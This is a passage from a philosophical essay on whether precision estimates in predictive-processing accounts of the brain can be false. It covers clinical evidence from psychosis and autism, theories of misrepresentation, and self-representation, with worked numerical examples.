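A more relevant measure is calibration, the agreement between average confidence and accuracy. The averages that Rouy and colleagues report for detecting faces imply that healthy people were right on about 80% of trials, with average confidence of 93%, while patients were right on about 73%, with average confidence of 90%. Patients were overconfident by about 17 percentage points and healthy people by about 12. This rough calculation is weak evidence of a difference, because healthy people might be just as overconfident if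 the task were as hard for them as for the patients.

### Noisier signals in autism

Hohendorf and Bauer's review excluded conditions that researchers attribute mainly to brain development, including autism. The best evidence from autistic people comes from Zaidel and colleagues, whose autistic participants weighted vision and balance correctly. But someone who overestimated the precision of both senses equally would also have weighted them correctly.

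*Unreliable evoked responses in autism* (Dinstein et al., 2012) reported that autistic adults' fMRI responses to the same sights, sounds and touches varied more from trial to trial than those of non-autistic adults, which suggests noisier signals. *An Examination of the Neural Unreliability Thesis of Autism* (Butler et al., 2017) found no convincing sign of this in EEG recordings. fMRI and EEG measure different aspects of brain activity, so both results could be correct, but greater variability is not an established feature of autism.

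If autistic people's sensory signals are noisier, a low weight on those signals is correct, and relying on them as much as everyone else does would be a mistake. For example, if the prior has a precision of 1 and the signals have a precision of 0.25, the correct weight for a prediction error is 0.2. A person who gives it the typical weight of 0.5 is treating the signals as four times as precise as they are.

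About half of the findings in Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès's review showed no difference between autistic and non-autistic people in how they used priors. Without a measure of sensory noise, we cannot conclude from such a result that autistic people's precision estimates are normal. The same applies to schizophrenia, where Kholghi and Northoff found that brain responses to tones were less consistent.

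A noisy brain response does not always mean noisy perception, because some of the variation may come from activity that has no effect on what the person perceives, or that later processing averages out. To link the two, researchers would need to show that people with more variable responses are also worse at telling similar stimuli apart.

### Confidence in functional disorders

Hohendorf and Bauer found only one eligible study of a functional disorder, which compared 14 patients with functional cognitive disorder and 42 healthy people on a visual task. Rouy and colleagues cite research on this condition as evidence that people's overall view of their abilities can change independently of their confidence in single answers. A patient might therefore say their memory is terrible yet judge correctly, each time, whether they have remembered something.

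This distinction matters for the proposal that these patients underestimate their own cognitive ability. They could underestimate their memory even if the estimates their brains use while remembering are accurate.

For movement, pain and other bodily symptoms, the closest attempt to measure actual and estimated noise separately is Smith and colleagues' heartbeat task, but it had no separate measure of the noise between the heart and the brain.

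### An experiment that could separate the faults

Very little of the clinical evidence therefore meets the standard. Zaidel and colleagues measured actual noise and sensory weights but not confidence. Rouy and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence but not weights. In their study of psychosis, Haarsma and colleagues knew how variable the rewards were, but not how much noise the patients added. None of these experiments shows that a patient's precision estimate is persistently wrong.

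A better experiment would combine three tasks. Suppose researchers want to know whether people who hear voices misjudge the precision of their hearing. In the first task, a sound comes from 1 degree to the left or right of straight ahead, and the participant says which side. Their accuracy gives the actual noise in their hearing.

In the second, the participant can bet on their answer or enter a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. Someone who chooses the bet over a 60% lottery but not over a 70% lottery must be between 60% and 70% confident in their answer. Because the prize is the same either way, their attitude to risk should not matter.

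In the third task, the participant first learns that sounds usually come from near the middle, with a variance of 1 and so a prior precision of 1. They then point to where they think each sound came from. The more they rely on this expectation, the closer to the middle they point. With this prior, the possible faults produce different results.

| Case | Actual precision | Precision estimate | Correct answers | Confidence shown by bets | Average response to a sound at 2 degrees |
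|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy hearing | 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 1.0 degrees |
| Noisier signals, accurate estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 69% | 69% | 0.4 degrees |
| Normal signals, wrong estimate | 1 | 0.25 | 84% | 64% | 0.4 degrees |
| Right estimate, wrongly applied | 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 0.4 degrees |

The researchers would also need to check that everyone had learned where the sounds usually came from, since an overly precise prior would pull responses towards the middle too. They could ask participants to mark the range where most sounds had occurred.

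Researchers could also compare the patients with healthy people who hear the sounds through enough added noise to make as many mistakes. If the patients' signals are noisier and they estimate that noise accurately, the two groups should bet and point alike. Testing patients again as they hear voices more or less often would show whether a wrong estimate comes and goes with the symptom.

### Confidence may use a different estimate

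The last row of the table has a second explanation. The brain might use one precision estimate to locate the sound and another to decide how confident to be. A patient could then locate the sound using an estimate of 0.25 but place bets using the correct value.

Confidence depends on more than the sensory signal. Rahnev describes experiments in which false feedback that people were bad at a task made them less confident, although their accuracy did not change. Confidence also carries over from one trial to the next, even between unrelated tasks, and can depend on the physical effort of giving an answer. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex lowered people's confidence without changing their accuracy.

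These results do not prove that perception and confidence use separate precision estimates. In a choice between two equally likely options, accuracy does not depend on the precision estimate. If perception and confidence shared one estimate, changing it with false feedback or magnetic pulses would therefore alter confidence without affecting accuracy.

The pointing task would be a better test, because a lower estimate of sensory precision should draw people's responses towards the middle. Researchers could give healthy people false feedback about their hearing and see whether their pointing changes along with their bets. If only the bets changed, confidence ratings would be a poor guide to the precision estimate used in perception. Patients with normal confidence could then still have aberrant precision, and abnormal confidence would be weak evidence for it.

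## Whether a wrong precision estimate is a misrepresentation

Suppose an experiment with sounds and bets showed that a patient's brain uses a precision of 4 for signals whose actual precision is 0.25. This mismatch would make the brain's value false only if the value's correctness condition is that it match the actual precision. One of the most detailed arguments for that condition concerns ordinary movement rather than illness.

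### Turning down the senses in order to move

Wiese's *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (2017) starts from active inference, in which the brain has to lower its estimate of sensory precision before a movement. Otherwise, signals from a resting arm would correct the prediction that the arm is reaching for a pencil. According to Wiese, the brain lowers the estimate regardless of how noisy the signals are. If the signals from the arm are as reliable as they were a second earlier, the estimate is now too low.

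An inaccurate value misrepresents something only if it is a representation. Wiese uses a test from the philosopher William Ramsey, on which a state counts as a representation only if its content matters to the job it does. A light switch fails this test because it can control a lamp without being about anything. Wiese argues that the precision estimate reduces the influence of sensory errors during a movement rather than switching the senses off. In the force-matching task, people still feel the force they produce, only less strongly. The value therefore still does the job of a precision estimate, which is to control how much the errors count.

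Wiese also argues that the misrepresentation is useful in itself, using distinctions from a 2009 paper by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett. A convex rear-view mirror makes cars look further away than they are. Drivers accept this to get a wider view, but the false distance does not help them. By contrast, parents who overrate their children may be better parents because of it. Wiese compares the lowered precision estimate to the parents' belief, because the low value itself reliably makes movement possible.

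A referee suggested that a more accurate estimate might be even more useful, as a more accurate watch would be. Wiese replies that a person with an accurate estimate could hardly move. The brain could compensate by making its prediction of the movement more precise, but the simulated agent that did this inferred an opposing force that was not there.

The philosopher Andy Clark raised another objection. In predictive processing, attention is the process of optimising precision estimates, so lowering them before a movement amounts to attending away from the arm, and it is unclear why an optimised estimate should count as false. Wiese answers that an estimate can be the best one for acting without matching the noise. One could also object that precision estimates serve to direct attention, and that attending away from something is not a false claim about it. Wiese agrees that attention is not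 a representation, but says the computational models that explain attention contain representations.

This last reply is circular. The models do contain a variable that researchers call a precision estimate, but the question is whether its counterpart in the brain represents noise. The argument about the switch has a similar gap. The senses keep some influence, which shows that the brain can adjust the value by degrees rather than just turn it on or off. A dimmer can also adjust a lamp's brightness by degrees, but it doesn't represent anything.

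Active inference's account of movement gives another reason for doubt. For a muscle to contract, the nervous system must give low precision to the errors that travel up to the brain, or they will correct the prediction of movement, and high precision to the errors that drive the reflexes. Both precisions apply to signals from the same muscle at the same time. At least one of them must be wrong if both are estimates of how reliable those signals are, but they don't conflict if they are only gains on two pathways.

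The argument also depends on active inference being true, as Wiese acknowledges. George Van Doorn and colleagues found some evidence for it in a tickling experiment. They disturbed people's movements without their noticing, which made the touch less predictable, but people found their own touch no more ticklish than usual. This result is hard for forward-model theories to explain. However, the force-matching experiments by Valè and colleagues are easier to explain with a forward model, so this premise remains uncertain.

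### Inaccuracy without disorder

If Wiese is right, healthy people misjudge the precision of their senses every time they move. Whether an estimate is accurate is then a separate question from whether the person is ill, and the simulations include accurate and inaccurate estimates in both health and illness.

| | Estimate matches the noise | Estimate does not match the noise |
|---|---|---|
| No symptom | Agent that correctly follows birdsong | Agent that lowers its sensory precision to press on itself |
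| Symptom | Agent that keeps its sensory precision high and infers an opposing force | Agent that hears birdsong after the song has ended |

Clinical researchers therefore cannot infer from a patient's symptoms that the patient's precision estimate is false. To explain the symptoms by a false estimate, they would have to show both that the estimate is false and that healthy people either do not make the same error or make it at different times. A treatment that made a patient's estimates more accurate could do harm if the patient needed an inaccurate one to move normally.

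### Two measures of misrepresentation

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, offer a theory of how parts of a generative model could be true or false. On their theory, the model as a whole represents the world because the relations between its parts resemble the relations between causes in the world, and because the system relies on this resemblance to perform its tasks. Each part then stands for whatever it corresponds to in the world, as a dot on a map stands for a particular station because of its position among the other dots.

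The model in the opening example has one part for the quantity the system estimates, one for how much that quantity varies, and one for the noise in the signal. On this theory, the part for noise corresponds to the actual noise and is wrong if it differs from it.

To measure misrepresentation, Kiefer and Hohwy use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same possibilities. It is the average difference between their log probabilities, where the average gives more weight to whatever the first distribution considers likely. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For two bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the formula is:

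divergence = ½ × [ln(v₂/v₁) + (v₁ + (m₁ − m₂)²)/v₂ − 1]

Their internal measure compares the conclusion a system reaches with the conclusion that follows from its own model. The two can differ because exact inference is usually too difficult for a brain, so it has to approximate. Their external measure compares what follows from the model with the probabilities determined by the actual causes in the world. An outside observer could in principle calculate the external measure, but only the internal one is available to the system.

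In the worked example, the system that took the sensory precision to be 4 instead of 0.25 estimated 8, with a variance of 0.2. Both values follow correctly from its model, so the internal measure is 0.

The external measure needs something to represent the world, and a reasonable choice is the conclusion of an observer who knows the true noise. The single true value can't be used because any uncertainty, however well justified, would make the divergence from it infinite. The observer's conclusion has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.8, and the external measure is then ½ × (1.39 + 45.25 − 1), or about 22.8 nats. This is so large partly because an input of 10 is very rare. Averaged over the inputs the system would receive, the divergence is about 1.4 nats.

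The same calculation distinguishes the three faults that all lead a patient to answer 2 instead of 8.

| Case | Actual precision | Precision estimate | Internal measure (nats) | External measure (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier signals, accurate estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal signals, wrong estimate | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 90.8 |
| Right estimate, wrongly applied | 4 | 4 | 90.0 | 0 |

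The patient with noisier signals does not misrepresent anything. The patient with the wrong precision estimate reasons correctly from a false model. The patient who misapplies the right estimate has a true model but makes a mistake in reasoning from it.

However, both measures evaluate the system's beliefs about the quantity, not the precision estimate. A false prior would also increase the external measure, so a positive value shows that something in the model is false but doesn't identify what it is.

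Kiefer and Hohwy expect the internal measure to track the external one over time, because the system keeps learning from the world. Aberrant precision is supposed to persist, so it would be a case where the internal measure has not come to track the external one. A system that reasons exactly from its model will have an internal measure of 0 however wrong its precision estimate is.

Wiese's example is also hard to reconcile with the theory that a model works because it resembles the world, since the precision estimate before a movement works because it doesn't match the noise. Kiefer and Hohwy could reply that only one part of the model is inaccurate, and that the person could not reach for the pencil unless most of the rest were accurate.

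### Optimal inference from an unusual model

In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) distinguish failures of inference from failures of the model behind it, and argue that patients may reason perfectly well from an unusual model.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player is offered between 9 and 35 pence and can either take it or wait for a possible 80 pence, at the risk of losing the offer. In their simulations, an agent took the money early if it had little confidence that its plans would succeed, or if it was confident but expected the offer to disappear soon. They connect the first pattern with addiction and the second with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Researchers who recorded only that both agents did worse than they could have would miss the difference between them.

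Patients can misrepresent even when their inference is optimal, because optimal inference guarantees only that the internal measure is 0. The system that answered 8 reasoned optimally, but its external measure was still 22.8 nats. Schwartenbeck and colleagues do not deny this, since they describe many disorders as false inference from aberrant beliefs, including beliefs about precision.

*Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* also judges models by an outside standard. It appeals to the good regulator theorem, which states that a system can control its surroundings effectively only if it is a good model of them. A brain whose priors are far from the truth should therefore control its body or surroundings badly. But if Wiese is right that people use an inaccurate value to control their arms, a good model doesn't need to be accurate in every value.

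As *What is value* states it, the complete class theorem does not support the stronger claim that *any* behaviour is optimal under some set of beliefs, because it covers only admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Suppose someone always overestimates by 20%, answering 12 to an input of 10. If the penalty is the squared error, repeating the input would do better on average whatever the true value is. The overestimating rule is therefore not admissible, and no prior can make it optimal.

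Researchers can get around this by choosing the penalty as well as the prior. *Observing the Observer (I)* notes that some combination of the two will always make the observed decisions optimal. For the person who overestimates, a severe penalty for answers that are too low might make the overestimates optimal. But if researchers can choose both freely, we learn almost nothing about the patient from calling the behaviour optimal.

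The theorem also does not show that the patient has the beliefs that would make the behaviour optimal. The patient who misapplies the right estimate has a sensory precision of 4 and a prior precision of 1, but gives a prediction error a weight of 0.2. Someone with the same sensory precision and a prior precision of 16 would give exactly the same answers and be reasoning perfectly. The two would still differ in how much error they expect (0.2 for the patient and 0.05 for the other person). *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* accepts that researchers can describe any behaviour as optimal, but still gives drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples of broken inference.

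### Deciding what is normal

Crippen (2026), in *Errors or Adaptations?*, objects instead that predictive theorists decide for themselves how precise a healthy person's expectations should be. One example is a student with ADHD who is disturbed in a library by a tennis ball bouncing ten storeys below. A theorist might say that the student's expectation of quiet is too precise. But among the Ariaal of Kenya, nomads with traits associated with ADHD do better at tasks such as securing food. This raises the question of whether such a nomad would become ill by moving to a city and recover by going home.

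Crippen raises the same problem for theories that trace schizophrenia to a faulty model of one's own agency. He asks "aberrant from whose perspective?" because people's sense of agency varies between cultures.

The objection works better against the word "aberrant" than against "false". A signal's variance does not depend on what most people assume or on what a psychiatrist considers healthy. The participants who misjudged the noise in scattered lines were ordinary people, and someone with a very unusual estimate could be right.

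Crippen also argues that the line between caution and illness depends on how dangerous a person's surroundings are and what each kind of mistake would cost. This does matter for accuracy, because it affects what researchers can infer from behaviour. Suppose a survivor of abuse gets up to check whenever the floor creaks. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of danger is higher than this:

cost of a needless check / (cost of a needless check + cost of missing a danger)

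If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as checking needlessly, it is worth checking whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. Someone who correctly believes that a creak means danger 2% of the time should therefore get up to check every time, although 98% of the checks will be needless. A researcher who ignored how much worse it is to miss a danger might conclude that this person's expectation of threat is too precise, even though none of the person's estimates are wrong.

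A cue's reliability also depends on where and when one measures it. A creak may be a reliable sign of danger in a violent relative's home but not in a new flat, so an estimate can become false when someone moves house, just as a street map becomes false when the city changes. In an experiment, the researchers settle this by choosing the stimuli. In a clinic, someone has to decide whether to compare the patient's estimate with the cue's reliability over the last week, the past ten years or the years to come, and Crippen is right that the mathematics does not determine which period to use.

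Large prediction errors are not always a sign of a false model either. Crippen points out that a person who expects harm and takes steps to avoid it will keep being wrong, because the harm does not happen. But if the person predicts that harm will come *unless* they act, its absence is not a prediction error.

Crippen does not deny that many of these patients need treatment, and accepts that psychiatry in general relies on similar assumptions about what is normal.

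### Is precision only a volume control?

One objection to all of this is that precision is only gain, which can be too high or too low but not inaccurate. Kiefer and Hohwy discuss a version of it by the philosopher Nicoletta Orlandi, who argues that the priors in predictive theories are biases, which incline the visual system towards certain results but have no accuracy conditions. A door that swings shut because its hinges are crooked is biased in this sense, but it isn't mistaken about where it should be.

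Kiefer and Hohwy reply that the model as a whole represents the world, whereas Orlandi considers its parts one at a time. They add that Orlandi's alternative can explain why the brain's guesses are usually right, but not how the brain comes to make them. For example, regularities in natural scenes can explain why it is usually right to guess that a line on the retina comes from a single edge, but not how the brain arrives at that guess.

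This reply is more convincing for expectations about edges than for gain. A prior about edges belongs to the model because it corresponds to something in the scene and the brain relies on that correspondence. To say the same of gain, researchers would have to show that gain corresponds to noise and that the brain relies on this correspondence too. Haarsma and colleagues' sulpiride experiment provides some evidence of this, but only for one kind of reliability.

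Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, doubt that the success of Bayesian models justifies believing in precision weighting. They argue that these models are not simpler, more unifying or more rational than other ways of handling uncertainty, such as using a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and that the evidence does not clearly favour them. If they are right, a "false precision estimate" may be only a number in a researcher's model that corresponds to nothing in the patient's brain.

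Experiments can help resolve this doubt. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* lists a lack of evidence for precision weighting as one finding that would count against Bayesian theories. But evidence that the brain changes the weight of its prediction errors would not show that it represents their reliability, because a volume control also changes the weight of a signal without representing how reliable the signal is.

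### What the mechanism is for

Some philosophers argue that the content of a state depends on its function, which depends on its history. Dretske bases the function on how the system learned to use the state, while Ruth Millikan and David Papineau base it on why natural selection favoured the state.

To apply such a theory to precision, researchers would have to show that the brain has its gain mechanism because it matched gain to reliability and this match was useful. This is plausible for perception. In the worked example, the average squared error was 0.8 with an accurate precision estimate and 2.6 with an inflated one, so an animal would benefit from getting the precision right.

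However, the size of the error depends only on the weight, which is a ratio of two precisions. Natural selection might therefore have favoured a mechanism that produces the right weight without representing either precision. Its state would be more like the instruction "move a fifth of the way" than the statement "the variance is 4". For evidence that the mechanism does represent a precision, researchers would need to find a use for which the ratio isn't enough. For example, someone deciding whether to look again needs to know how large their remaining error is likely to be, which depends on the precisions themselves.

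Function-based theories also pose a problem for Wiese. If the function of the low precision estimate before a movement is to make the movement possible, the estimate does what it should, and there seems to be no reason to call it false. Wiese says only that the low estimate has a useful function now, not that evolution favoured it. But if that function is to permit movement, it is still unclear why the estimate should be judged by how well it matches the noise.

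Wiese could answer by comparing the brain to someone who sets a clock five minutes fast to avoid missing trains. The setting is useful and deliberate, but the time shown is still wrong because a clock's function is to show the correct time. Similarly, the low value could be false because the mechanism's usual function is to estimate reliability, and the brain exploits this function in order to move. This answer works only if estimating reliability is the mechanism's main function. If weakening the senses during movement is just as old and important, there is no more reason to judge the value by one function than by the other.

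If the mechanism's main function is to estimate reliability, patients could have a false estimate for different reasons. A drug that blocks a receptor might stop the gain from changing with reliability, which would be both a malfunction and a misrepresentation. In someone who grew up with unreliable signals, the mechanism might work perfectly and still misrepresent reliability in new surroundings.

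### Learning from second-order errors

A precision estimate would have a better claim to be a representation if the brain itself checked the estimate against the evidence and corrected it. Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits*, describe how it could do so. In their model, each area of the cortex sends the area below it a prediction along with the precision of that prediction. They call this precision "confidence", but distinguish it from the feeling of being confident. The lower area then calculates two errors. One is the ordinary prediction error, e. The other is a second-order error, d, which compares the variance that the precision estimate, p, implies with the squared error that actually occurs:

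d = (1/p − e²)/2

Suppose the precision estimate is 4, which implies an average squared error of 0.25, but the prediction errors actually have a variance of 4. The average second-order error is then (0.25 − 4)/2, or −1.875, and the negative sign means that the precision estimate is too high. If the estimate were 0.25, the average would be 0. Only the average shows whether the estimate is right, because on single trials even the right estimate gives a second-order error of 2 after a perfect prediction and −6 after a prediction error of 4.

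The system learns by changing the connections that carry the precision estimate:

change in connection ∝ d × activity of the sending cell

Only connections from active cells change, so the system can learn one precision for fog and another for daylight. If an estimate of 4 changed by a tenth of the average second-order error at each step, it would fall to about 0.25 in 25 steps. In simulations, Granier and colleagues' network could learn the correct precision for different contexts, provided an extra mechanism kept the estimate from becoming negative.

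The system treats a mismatch between expected and actual squared errors as something to correct, whether or not an outside observer calls it a mistake. This seems to provide a standard that a manual volume control lacks. But many radios also correct themselves, adjusting their amplification until the average output reaches a set level. The second-order error averages 0 when p × e² averages 1, so one could equally describe the learning rule as an automatic volume control that keeps the average weighted squared error at 1.

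Another result makes the comparison with a radio less convincing. Granier and colleagues trained their network on two categories that had the same average but different spreads. Suppose both averages are 0, and the variances are 0.25 and 4. An input of 3 is more than five million times as probable in the wide category as in the narrow one, while an input of 0.5 is about 2.5 times as probable in the narrow one. The network solved tasks of this kind because its second-order errors also affected its conclusion about the category. An otherwise similar network without those errors could not. The network therefore uses precision as a premise about how spread out things are, which a radio does not do with its volume setting, and a false premise would lead the network to the wrong category.

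It is still unknown whether the brain does this. Granier and colleagues propose that certain cells in an upper layer of the cortex carry second-order errors, so researchers could look for cells whose activity depends on the difference between expected and actual squared errors.

Even a brain that learned in this way could settle on a false estimate. In the worked example, the quantity has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, so the inputs have a variance of 5. A system that took the quantity's variance to be 4.75 and the noise variance to be 0.25 would also expect inputs with a variance of 5. Its squared errors in predicting the inputs would be as large as it expected, so it would have nothing to correct. But it would give each input a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.2, and its average squared error about the quantity would be 3.6 instead of 0.8. Kiefer and Hohwy reject an earlier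 measure of misrepresentation, by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, for a similar reason. It compares only the inputs a network predicts with those it gets, and different causes can produce the same inputs.

An inflated precision estimate can also keep the system from detecting that it is inflated. The average second-order error of −1.875 applies only if the system compares the signal with the true value, which it might learn from feedback or another sense. Otherwise, it can only compare the signal with its own revised estimate, and Granier and colleagues' rule uses the errors that remain after this revision. A system with a prior precision of 1 and a sensory precision estimate of 4 moves its estimate 80% of the way to each input. The remaining squared error averages only 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 the system expects. The second-order error is then slightly positive, so the system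 raises a precision estimate that is already sixteen times too high. It could avoid this by adding the variance of its revised estimate, also 0.2, to the remaining squared error. The total of 0.4 would exceed 0.25 and make the second-order error negative.

Learning from second-order errors gives a system its own standard, which is that its errors should be as large as it expects. This standard doesn't require the precision estimate to match the noise in the signal, and that affects Wiese's example. Just before a movement, the brain predicts the signals of a moving arm and receives those of a still one. Suppose they are 3 units apart and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The squared prediction error then averages 9.25, and the precision estimate that fits it is about 0.11, whereas the noise alone would give 4. Lowering the estimate before a movement therefore makes it false as an estimate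 of the noise, as Wiese says, but more accurate as an estimate of the size of the prediction errors. Granier and colleagues' equation uses the squared error, which includes both the consistent gap of 3 units and the scatter around it, although one could object that only the scatter should count towards a variance.

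## Whether the misrepresented thing is the system's own state

Suppose that, despite these doubts, a precision estimate can be false. A patient with a false estimate for a visual signal might be wrong about their own sensory signals, or about external conditions that make things hard to see, such as poor light or fog. If the error is only about those conditions, the estimate does not misrepresent the patient's own state.

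### The case for the system's own signals

Researchers define precision over prediction errors, which exist only inside the system that made the prediction. This is the simplest reason to think that precision estimates are about the system itself. Andy Clark says that estimating precision has "a kind of meta-representational feel", because the brain is in effect estimating how uncertain its own representations are. A metarepresentation is a representation of a representation, such as the belief that a map is out of date.

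Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, argue that prediction errors are themselves metarepresentations. They take the content of an error signal to be how far off the earlier prediction was, because when the signal leads a higher level of the hierarchy to revise its model, the revision improves later predictions only if the signal indicates this correctly. They adapt the argument from Shea, who made it about brain signals that track the gap between expected and actual rewards. If they are right, an estimate of how much these errors vary is about signals that are themselves about predictions.

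But an error signal could also be about the world. If someone expects a bath to be 38 degrees and it feels like 41, the signal could mean that the prediction was 3 degrees too low or that the bath is 3 degrees warmer than 38. Either reading would justify the same revision. Pain and Mann give error signals some content about the world. In their example of someone who mistakes a pile of clothes for an intruder, the errors are also about what is in the room.

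The second-order errors described by Granier and colleagues compare the precision estimate with the system's own squared errors, but this does not establish that the estimate is about the system's own state. A system can use one thing as evidence about another. A doctor looks at the mercury in a thermometer to learn about the patient, and a brain might likewise use its own errors to estimate how foggy it is outside.

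### Noise from the fog and noise from the eye

Suppose two drivers are judging the distance to the car ahead. For each, the visual signal scatters around the true distance with a variance of 4. One has good eyesight and is driving through thick fog, which contributes 3 of the 4. The other is short-sighted and driving through thin fog, which contributes only 1. (Variances add when the sources of noise are independent.) If the prior has a precision of 1, the right weights are as follows.

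| Driver | Variance from fog | Variance from eyes | Total variance | Right weight in the fog | Right weight once the fog lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good eyesight, thick fog | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Short-sighted, thin fog | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Both drivers should use a precision of 0.25 while the fog lasts. A brain can get this value exactly right without any information about how much of the noise comes from its own eyes.

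The same is true of mistakes. If both drivers assume a variance of 1, both have missed a variance of 3, and their brains use the same wrong number in the same way. We might say that one has overlooked the fog and the other their poor eyesight, but nothing about the estimate itself makes it a mistake about the weather in one case and about the driver in the other.

The total variance is how far the signal scatters around the true distance to the car ahead. That scatter depends on the driver, the car and the air between them, so an estimate of it can become false when fog comes down, even though the driver's eyes and brain work exactly as before. One could reasonably reply that the total is still the variance of an internal signal, because the noise, wherever it came from, is now in the signal that reaches the brain, and the estimate is true or false of that signal. But how much the signal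 varies also includes the changes it should show when the car ahead moves, so it is not the variance being estimated.

The reply also establishes very little. Someone who thinks the newspaper on their kitchen table is unreliable has a belief about something in their house, but not about themselves.

A brain could estimate its own share of the noise as well as the total. Once the fog lifts, the driver with good eyesight should raise the weight to 0.5, and the short-sighted driver should raise it only to 0.25. If they made these changes immediately, they might know how much of the noise was their own, or they might only remember one total for fog and another for clear air.

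A new combination of conditions would be a better test. Suppose the driver with good eyesight has learned a total variance of 1 for clear air, 4 for fog, and 6 for clear air with smeared glasses, so fog adds 3 and smears add 5. When the driver first wears smeared glasses in fog, the total is 9 and the right weight is 0.1. A brain that had stored only the totals might settle on a variance between 4 and 6, which would give a weight of about 0.17. A driver who used 0.1 on the first attempt would probably have separated the sources of noise.

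This would still not show that the driver's brain treats the smears as a problem with the driver's own view. If it did, the driver should expect the blur to continue indoors, trust a passenger's view more than their own, and wipe the glasses instead of waiting for the fog to lift.

### What self-representation could require

Someone who sees a tired face in a shop window without realising it is their own reflection is thinking about themselves only by accident. When they recognise the face, they represent the tiredness as their own. A state that represents itself is a third case. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is about itself, but involves no recognition that anything belongs to anyone.

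A precision estimate could therefore be about a state that happens to be the system's own, represent that state *as* the system's own, or represent itself. If the reply about internal signals works, it shows only the first of these.

The brain's special access to its signals is not enough for it to represent them as its own. Schwengerer (2018), in *Self-Knowledge in a Predictive Processing Framework*, lists three features of self-knowledge that a theory should explain. We learn about our own minds differently from how we learn about other people's, we are usually right, and we can be wrong. Precision estimates plausibly have all three features, but so does a printer's ink gauge, which can measure only that printer's ink, is usually right and can be wrong. The gauge does not represent the ink as its own, so the three features are not enough.

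Schwengerer builds on Jakob Hohwy's suggestion that the brain has two parallel hierarchies, one that predicts sensory input and one that predicts the person's experiences. Someone who switches on a powerful lamp may correctly predict the light that reaches their eyes and still be surprised by how dazzling it seems. Changing the model of the lamp would make the sensory prediction worse, so the brain should change its model of the experience instead.

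An ordinary precision estimate belongs to the first hierarchy, which models the world, because it helps the brain perceive objects such as a lamp correctly. A second hierarchy that modelled the person's own mind would also need precision estimates, and an error in one of those would be much closer to an error about that mind. But the clinical theories rarely place the error there, and Schwengerer finds Hohwy vague about how the second hierarchy would work.

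Another candidate is the feeling of knowing. A quiz contestant may press the buzzer before the answer comes to mind because they feel that they know it. *Metacognitive Feelings*, by Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), proposes that such feelings arise when the brain uses changes in the body to predict how quickly the errors in a mental process, such as remembering a name, will shrink. The feeling concerns the person's own abilities, and it can mislead them. In one experiment the paper describes, an unnoticeable vibration under the seat made people more likely to say they recognised an item, whether or not they had seen it before. However, the feeling reflects how fast errors are expected to shrink, not how precise they are.

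Even behaviour that seems to depend on monitoring one's own uncertainty may not require it. Some animals decline a difficult test and take a smaller, certain reward, and researchers have often concluded that these animals know when they are unsure. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that estimates of risk explain this behaviour better, because the animal needs to represent only that a choice is likely to turn out badly. Similarly, a driver could slow down in fog because the road seems dangerous, without representing anything about their own vision.

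A precision estimate might instead help a person notice their own states. Philosophers call an experience transparent if the person seems to be in direct contact with the world, and opaque if they are aware of it as an experience, as when blurred vision draws attention to the act of seeing. Limanowski and Friston (2018) propose in *‘Seeing the Dark’* that precision helps make perceptual evidence opaque when people attend to it introspectively. If so, a change in precision would help a person notice a perception as their own. But the precision estimate would not necessarily represent the perception as theirs, just as turning on a light helps someone see a room without depicting it.

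### Same-order theories and states that represent themselves

The idea that a mental state could represent itself comes largely from research on consciousness. According to higher-order theories, a perception is conscious if the person also has another state that represents it in the right way. *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness* (Kriegel, 2007) defends a rival view, on which the two states are not independent. In the strongest form of this view, they are the same state, so a conscious perception represents itself. According to *Subjective Consciousness*, a discussion of Kriegel's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a visual experience of a ripe tomato attributes a property to the tomato and also represents itself as having a certain content.

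The strongest version has a serious problem. Many philosophers who want to explain representation scientifically think that a state represents something partly because that thing causes it, but a state cannot cause itself. Kriegel therefore prefers a version in which a conscious state has two parts, one of which represents the other. The parts form a single state only if a real psychological process binds them together. The representing part can also represent the whole state by representing the other part, as a painting of a cabinet's front door can depict the cabinet.

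A precision estimate for a visual signal is about the signal, whose past scatter can cause the estimate in the ordinary way. The estimate does not seem to represent itself in the strongest sense, because to do that it would have to be about its own accuracy. A brain could estimate the noise variance as 4, give or take 1, but the "give or take 1" is a second estimate, about the first, as on a higher-order theory.

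The two-part version is more promising. A weather forecast of "20 degrees, give or take 2" is a single forecast, and the margin seems to be about how accurate the 20 is. If the brain binds each prediction to its precision, one part of the resulting state may represent the other. Granier and colleagues' model, in which each brain area sends its prediction and precision together, could be the mechanism.

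But the whole forecast may be only about the weather. It means that the temperature will probably be between 18 and 22 degrees, and we can understand this without thinking about forecasts. A bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 2 describes both readings, so we cannot use the mathematics to choose between them. The weather-only reading also fits Carruthers and Williams's explanation of how animals choose.

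Kriegel would probably not accept the comparison. On his theory, the right kind of self-representation makes a state conscious, so if binding a precision to a prediction were self-representation of that kind, even the predictions that control reflexes would be conscious.

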